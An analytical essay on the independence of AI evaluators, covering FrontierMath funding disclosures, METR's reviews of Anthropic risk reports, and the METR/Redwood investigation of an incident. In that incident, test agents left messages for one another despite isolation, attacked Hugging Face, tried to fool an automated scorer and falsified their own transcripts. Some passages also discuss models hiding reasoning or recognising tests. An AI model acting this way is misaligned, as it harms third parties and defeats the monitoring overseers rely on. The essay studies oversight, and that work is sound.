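Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It has mostly made the disclosures easy to find. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, with a link to a conflict-of-interest statement. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reprints the notice alongside the scores.

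OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the private holdout had 20 problems, or 40% of the set, compared with a sixth of the original 300. A larger holdout makes a suspicious difference in scores easier to detect.

Epoch's newest benchmark also differs in ownership. FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, consists of questions that no mathematician has solved, each with a "verifier", a program that checks a proposed answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the benchmark as Epoch's sole property and offers the verifiers for sale to anyone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also commits Epoch to granting access uniformly and giving no buyer exclusive access. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer.

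Epoch AI's *Funders* names donors and clients. It lists OpenAI as a client three times, for developing FrontierMath, for a 2026 audit of its data, and for the new verifiers. It also lists Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch gives the size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more but doesn't say what companies paid for its work. Readers can see that a tie exists but not whether it supplies 2% or 20% of Epoch's income, which affects how hard it would be for Epoch to lose the client.

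OpenAI's ownership may also have delayed the correction of errors in FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark. The errors had gone uncorrected for up to nineteen months. Epoch would have kept most of the problems private under any owner, but it also needed OpenAI's permission to show them to an outside mathematician who might have noticed the mistakes.

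### The tie and the secrecy

OpenAI's money would have created a conflict of interest even if Epoch had announced it on the first day. OpenAI owned the benchmark and was also one of the companies it ranked, and Epoch had a reason to keep OpenAI happy. This kind of conflict is common and sometimes worth accepting. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, and without the money the benchmark might have been much smaller or not existed.

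The secrecy clause would have been a fault even if the money had influenced nothing. When people know about a financial tie, mathematicians can decline to contribute, journalists can mention the tie next to the score, and sceptical readers can ask for a holdout set. Nobody can correct for a bias they have no reason to suspect. Disclosure is therefore the minimum condition for judging whether funding did any harm. Brundage and colleagues include conflict-of-interest disclosures among their safeguards for auditors.

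A useful disclosure names the funder and says what the funder received. The December 20 acknowledgement mentioned OpenAI's support for FrontierMath but not that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions, which readers needed to know to interpret the o3 score. Epoch disclosed the ownership and access about a month later, after the criticism.

Some temporary secrecy about these relationships is reasonable, because news that an evaluator has just signed a contract could reveal that a new model is coming. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists lab relationships and funding among the information its confidentiality levels cover. The reason for secrecy no longer applies once the evaluator publishes a result that the relationship could have affected. A clause that keeps the contract terms themselves confidential, like the one in OpenAI's testing contracts, can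 prolong the secrecy after publication.

### Who else could pay

Some outside assessors decline OpenAI's offers of payment on principle. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should be modeled on larger, established industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as any grants or investments, separate from the evaluation contracts, from the companies it evaluates. The rule on investments became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can take on shareholders.

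A ban on outcome-based fees addresses the crudest form of influence but does little about repeat business. An evaluator paid the same whatever it reports can still fear that a harsh report will lose it future work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. They add that studies of financial auditing find that such incentives bias results in management's favor.

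METR refuses money from AI companies but uses their free model credits for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The credits are worth a lot, as the theft of one of its access keys showed. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing as one example that several companies provided free access even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. Credits do less damage to independence than cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them, but a research group that relies on free models for its daily work would find it expensive to replace them.

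Philanthropy pays for most of the rest. METR's supporters include foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and it now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes had earlier described a looser policy, under which METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

Donors also put pressure on evaluators. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving that add up to about $48 million, roughly 95% of all the listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch would find Coefficient Giving much harder to replace than any AI company. Many donors to AI evaluation worry about catastrophic risk, so a sceptic could say that alarming findings help an evaluator raise money. Koivula and Tlaie object that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to fund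 a system that would test every frontier model.

Government funders also have a stake in the results. METR's supporters include the UK's AI Security Institute, and a technical contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. A government may want its AI industry to look safe, or a regulator may want evidence for a rule it already favours. Governments can also demand secrecy. Epoch prefers public work but makes an exception for some government consulting on sensitive topics.

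Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no developer hires its own. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. On mid-2025 figures, that was about $10 million to $50 million for each leading developer, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society.

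The main problem with fees is that an evaluator can lose a contract over an unfavorable report, and the fund would reduce that risk. It would help less with findings that embarrass every developer at once, such as that none can reliably contain its most capable models, because all the contributors would have the same complaint. The plan also relies on companies choosing to contribute, at least at first, and those that join could later leave.

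### Access, jobs and shares

Under all of these arrangements, an evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the next model. A developer could pay its share into the fund and then give the fund's assessors a poor snapshot of the model and three days to test it. Koivula and Tlaie would address some of this by requiring sufficient access, giving assessors a protected way to report interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate. But a fund that relies on voluntary contributions would be in a weak position to sanction its contributors. Relationships can also influence an evaluator when no money changes hands, and METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies shaped some of its judgments in later risk reviews.

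People also move between evaluators and developers. An assessor who hopes for a job at the company under test has a personal reason to go easy on it, however the evaluator is funded. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its recruiting because AI companies were offering so much, and METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs. Good pay makes a move less tempting. A waiting period before assessors could join a company they had tested would be a stronger safeguard, but it might put off the applicants METR wants most. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company, as the UK requires for listed companies' auditors. This would be hard because only a few groups can do some of the tests.

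Evaluators that hire from AI companies face conflicts of interest over shares, because former employees often can't sell their stock for some time. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Recusal doesn't work when the organisation itself holds the shares, and Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch describes these as part of a diversified portfolio that would earn more if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. One benchmark score is unlikely to move such a portfolio much, and Epoch discloses the policy. But Epoch says it is neutral on AI progress, and it will still make money if investors become more optimistic about that progress.

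### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which METR contributed to. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, co-developed AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it states in every public report which arrangement applied. It accepts no funding that depends on results and allows no developer organisational or financial control over its work. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to redact unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it adds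 a redaction statement.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in protecting its questions. It keeps a holdout set that it shares with no outside party and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the other questions. For its private evaluations, it withholds solutions from developers and gives them only summary scores, so they can't pick out individual tasks and optimise for them. It also forbids developers by contract from training on any part of an evaluation. FrontierMath as it stood in December 2024 would have broken several of these rules.

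SecureBio's rule on redaction is harder to reconcile with the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, under which a hired tester needs written approval to publish anything. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release and published its own report on GPT-5.5, so it may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may have approved the report. AEF-1 is voluntary, unlike the auditor-independence rules in some proposed laws, and an evaluator that adopts it still needs the developer to sign a contract that permits compliance.

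## METR's risk reviews of AI companies

Since 2025 Anthropic has written risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR reads passages that Anthropic removes from the public version, then publishes its opinion of the argument and the removals. In a broader trial in early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their internal models for a joint report that none of them could veto.

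### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that helped cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules.

METR spent about ten weeks reviewing the argument in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent a draft to a small METR team on August 20 with the proposed redactions marked, and the team discussed it with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude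 Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. It let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen in an early version of the model.

METR asked Anthropic to fill in an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5. This time METR also tried to check the answers by asking to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good because employees who haven't seen the company's answers can't easily repeat a false one.

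METR's follow-up questions exposed an error. METR had asked how far training had put pressure on the model's reasoning traces, since a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide things. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information on the subject alongside another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the mistaken answer was confidential, only someone with access could have questioned it. METR had to take some other answers on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model.

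Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR judged by four criteria:

1. what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
2. whether the reasons Anthropic gave in public were accurate;
3. whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
4. whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

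METR found the redactions small and justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarise the passages that ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, because METR's own conclusions partly depended on them. The final public version says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but leaves out the estimate. Readers therefore know that METR saw a number and found it reassuring, which is more than they would learn from a plain redaction.

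METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims with little deliberation, leaving no evidence of them in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual NDA and made no changes. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential material.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR credits Anthropic with fixing many of the earlier problems, but readers mostly can't tell which ones, because METR published only its review of the final draft.

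### Two versions of the same review

METR changed this for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its draft on February 11, 2026 and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3. METR then published separate reviews of the February and March drafts. It also listed the issues it had dropped between the two reviews: two significant ones, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already answered privately.

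METR (2026) recommends the first version to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is sensible, because a developer that can fix every problem before anyone hears of it has less reason to get the argument right the first time. The second version is fairer to Anthropic, whose public report METR expected to change in similar ways.

METR had said the report should spell out which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as falsifiable claims. It withdrew this objection, among others, after Anthropic revised the report. It kept its main objection, that Opus 4.6 may recognise when it is being tested, which would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests.

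METR also criticised how Anthropic had used a staff survey. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 participants believed that, given better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its published system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) showed that five had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have pressured them. Anyone could have found this discrepancy by comparing the two documents, so part of a reviewer's value comes from having the time and standing to read carefully.

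The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR agreed that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to public understanding, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. It also noticed that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

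METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published information it shared privately with METR but left out of the report. This is a large gap, because a developer can avoid a visible redaction by leaving a fact out of the report and mentioning it in a message to the reviewer.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR had wanted an explanation for Opus 4.6's greater willingness to help with AI safety research. Anthropic gave one privately and METR marked the issue as resolved, so the public knows that METR is satisfied but not why. Anthropic also admitted privately that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR publicly reported that this made it slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

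Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, to veto the whole review. It intervened once, over a passage on how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. METR reworded the passage to reveal less, but kept the conclusion that the differences were too large for the older model's good behaviour to provide much assurance about the newer one.

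Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This discourages a veto, because people who know about the review will ask why if it never appears.

In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on whether a model could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but wrote that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

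The separate verdicts on the reasoning, the evidence and the conclusion are probably the most useful feature of these reviews, but summaries can easily omit them. For example, a headline saying that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have been accurate but rather misleading.

### More access and more redaction

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14. The report covered the period to July 15 and raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR reviewed two sections of the report under very different terms.

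Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes, none of them to METR's conclusions. The review came out on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced near-employee access for METR, but METR had started the review under the old terms and expected different terms in future.

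The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff the new access, along with company hardware and office space, and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

METR published two documents on November 5 after this kind of deeper investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

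METR used this right in the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

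| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, private answers, one staff interview | Review before publication, informally limited to confidential material | Changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, private answers | Redaction and a general veto | Had one minor point reworded |
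| October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and a veto | Made no redactions |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed the most text when it had the least formal power, probably because METR knew far more by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, including the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. A reviewer who has seen only a risk report has little to give away. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is, and a clean redaction statement may mean only that the reviewer saw nothing sensitive.

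Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since many people at Anthropic and METR worry about AI progress moving too fast. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, because both would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages.

Readers lost a lot to the redactions in this case. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts' opinions would help most with ambiguous evidence like this. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a more general argument of this kind six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk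 of losing control of AI, that companies don't make standardised claims for an auditor to verify, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give the evidence to people who don't depend on Anthropic's permission, without revealing it to competitors if Congress kept it confidential.

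Another weakness of these reviews is that they come late. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for weeks when METR finished its review in March, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without those uneventful weeks. The public did not learn until November, almost four months later, that METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR may have told Anthropic sooner, but by then the warning was no longer very early for the public.

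### Four companies and one report

Anthropic chose the argument in its own risk reports, and METR reviewed and criticised it. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

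The process had five steps.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw reasoning traces. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

2. METR wrote a private report for each company.

3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask METR to make a fact anonymous instead of removing it.

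4. METR wrote the public report and sent all four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR describes this as a courtesy and a notice, with no request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

5. METR published the report in May. It runs to more than 300 pages.

The companies could thus remove facts they had supplied, including evidence for a conclusion they disliked, but they couldn't stop METR from stating the conclusion. Under earlier agreements, including those with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval for certain evaluation reports as a whole. The change is a meaningful improvement, as METR says.

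According to METR's progress report for March to June, the access also let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, partly because it had information about how the companies had built their models. METR could report that none of the four companies' best models was able to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A statement like this is useful to the public and doesn't embarrass any one company, because it applies to all four.

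The pilot assessed companies rather than particular models, so METR didn't have to wait for a release. This is useful because an internal model can cause harm months before the public learns of it, or without ever being released.

### What the redaction statement covers

In its redaction statement for the report, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text marks. That does not guarantee that they removed very little.

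METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mention those removals individually or qualify the statement because of them.

If a company tells METR about five occasions on which an agent hid a mistake from its user, and asks METR to leave one out, METR can do so without comment as long as the other four support the same conclusion. But if a company asks METR to leave out the only evidence that its monitoring had failed for a month, METR should tell readers that something important is missing, even if it can't tell them what.

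This threshold is defensible, because flagging every deleted anecdote would make the important removals harder to notice. But companies are more likely to remove embarrassing details than flattering ones, so many small deletions could together make the report less critical, even if none of them is important by itself. METR could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing how many passages each company had removed, or at least the total.

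Readers can have some confidence in the threshold because METR has since issued a statement that was plainly unfavourable to a company. In November, METR said of Anthropic's redactions that most of the best evidence was missing, when it could have written something bland.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

METR let each company leave the pilot silently at any point before the company approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before the companies decided what to approve, so a company could apparently read the findings about itself and then withdraw, and the company with the worst findings would have the most reason to do so.

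The public therefore can't conclude much from the list of four participants, because a fifth company might have started and left. METR could announce when nobody had withdrawn, but if it did so after every such round, its silence after any other round would reveal a withdrawal.

The argument for letting companies withdraw silently is that the pilot had no precedent. A company's lawyers might reasonably refuse to let it join an untested process if withdrawing would attract press coverage, and METR would then have had no internal models to assess. This argument gets weaker with each round, because companies now know what the process involves.

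Anthropic's permission for METR to talk openly about the Opus 4.6 review would be a good model here. If METR could name the participants at the start, a company could still leave, but everyone would notice. The Opus 4.6 review was subject to a veto. The four-company report was not, but it allowed companies to withdraw unnoticed. There is no obvious reason why an agreement couldn't let METR name the participants and also rule out a veto.

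### Is METR the weaker party?

METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

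A reader commenting on METR's summary drew the conclusion that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

There are good reasons for this view. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it can't assess an internal model without the developer's consent. A developer that finds METR too troublesome can turn to another evaluator, and METR would have no way to replace the access it lost. Anthropic, for example, already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well.

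The omitted claims are weaker evidence for the reader's conclusion. By METR's account, they were both shaky and peripheral, and most careful writers would cut such claims about anyone, though the comment treats the omissions as concessions to protect the relationship. Readers can't check whether METR was equally strict with shaky claims that flattered a company. The lack of comparisons seems a bigger problem. A customer, regulator or prospective employee would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, and METR deliberately made that hard to work out.

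Some of METR's conduct since then suggests independence. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it much deeper access. Companies also need evaluators more than they used to. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so a public break with METR soon afterward would be awkward.

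METR has not yet had to deliver very bad news about a company's overall risk. In its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was low or very low. Nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that concluded the developer's best model was too dangerous to use, or how hard the evaluator would fight over the wording.

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite the compromises. It considers the pilot an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others can repeat, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such standards would help with the bargaining problem, since METR would no longer have to use up goodwill on each request.

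The reader's comment seems right about the negotiations but less persuasive as a reason to distrust the findings. The compromises METR lists mostly favour the companies, so an unflattering statement that remains despite them is probably well supported, though readers can infer much less from the absence of criticism.

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. The four companies will find it harder to leave quietly than the first time, because readers of a second report will notice if one is missing.

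## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's risk reviews dealt with harm that had not happened yet. In late July 2026 OpenAI brought METR in to study harm that had.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on July 20 and disclosed the link the next day.

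### What OpenAI agreed to

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in more detail than most evaluators can. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined under a contract with METR. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that may be working against their developers. On July 29, the three reached an agreement with OpenAI for two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

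OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The investigators had to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question, which could shift some of the blame to the benchmark. The question was still fair, because ExploitGym's own creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

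Everything else was out of scope. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation or planned fixes.

The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, had a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without guardrails, but not the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had encrypted and said its own researchers couldn't access either.

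OpenAI also limited what the investigators could take away. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also could not always check details after leaving the building. They describe one agent that apparently agreed to ruin its own chances of succeeding at its task for a group experiment, but they added this account off-site and could not confirm that the agent went through with it.

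The report would have been much worse if the investigation had lasted only the original two days. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators checked the selection by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

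After the investigators wrote in their draft that they could be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could follow. On that last visit, they found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Being free to describe the gaps in their data probably helped the investigators get more of it, but nothing in the published terms obliged OpenAI to provide it.

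### What the redaction statement leaves open

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI sent back comments or redactions four times between August 2 and August 24, and the investigators published on August 26.

OpenAI commented on more than confidential material. In response, the investigators made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". According to METR, OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation had not changed the tone. The investigators may have agreed with every edit, and some feedback surely made a complicated report easier to follow, but readers can't tell how the report read before OpenAI commented on it.

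The first page of the investigators' report has a redaction statement like the one METR used in its four-company report. It reads that, apart from places marked in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." Three pages later, the investigators explain that the statement concerns only "important information redacted that we were not able to agree on how to describe". For other redactions, they and OpenAI had agreed on wording to describe them.

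OpenAI could therefore remove something important and the statement would still be true, as long as the two sides agreed on a note about the removal. The statement tells readers that every important gap is marked, but not how many gaps there are or whether the notes say enough, and OpenAI had a say in the notes. One note says only that OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. Others cover the agents' budgets and the resets that interrupted their work. The investigators also warn that they may have rounded the counts in one chart by a method they deliberately don't describe.

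The scope also affects which facts count as "important to our conclusions". The investigators drew no conclusions about training, so a fact about training could matter a great deal to the public and still not meet that standard. A developer can therefore get a clean statement more easily by narrowing the questions.

The statement does give investigators some leverage. If OpenAI had rejected every honest description of an important removal, the investigators could apparently have said on the first page that something important was missing, which would have embarrassed OpenAI.

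### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI also published its own technical report on August 26. OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report and says their assessment informed its analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which may let OpenAI claim legal privilege over that work. METR and Redwood's investigation led to a public report.

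| Subject | OpenAI's report | Investigators' report | Reason for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards and break-out attempts in May | Covered | Mentioned as background | Before the period in scope |
| Security alert on June 27 | Covered | Absent | Outside the seven questions |
| Agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 | Covered | Mentioned as background | After the period in scope |
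| Causes in training, and remedies | Covered | Absent | Outside the seven questions |
| How the agents organised and divided their work | Brief | Covered at length | OpenAI's choice |
| Agents' reasoning in their own words | Almost absent | Thirty excerpts, plus paraphrases | OpenAI's choice |

The investigators' report is far more informative about what the agents did and thought. It counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. It shows that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and that some agents joined the attack after acknowledging that it was out of bounds. One agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

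The terms of the investigation did not stop OpenAI from publishing this kind of material itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also lacks code and the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. The investigators' second question covered the prompt, but they only summarise it.

The June 27 alert is the most serious omission from the investigators' report. That day a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

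The alert came within the period the investigators covered, but none of their questions addressed how OpenAI handled warnings. Their timeline goes from June 26 to an outage on July 4 and a security investigation the next day, so someone who read only their report would think OpenAI first noticed trouble in July. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the alert, but no outsider had a mandate to ask who made the decision or what they knew. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report showed little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture, subjects that the investigators' terms also kept them from examining.

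The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and mainly hoped to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. The investigators used an AI model to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, but it suggests that OpenAI's account is incomplete rather than simply wrong.

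Their disagreement about tampering is harder to resolve. OpenAI says it saw agents try to manipulate the record of their actions, but that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of that record, though all of these were small, obvious tests. The two statements may be about different logs. Whether they are is important because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring what agents think and do. An investigator with a mandate to check OpenAI's report could have asked which logs it meant.

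### Was it independent?

Critics of the investigation said that no other industry would call it independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, assembled the data and could cut the text. It will also decide whether to invite anyone after the next incident. The critics argued that OpenAI got good publicity for outside scrutiny while avoiding most of it. Some also said that three people were too few for the job.

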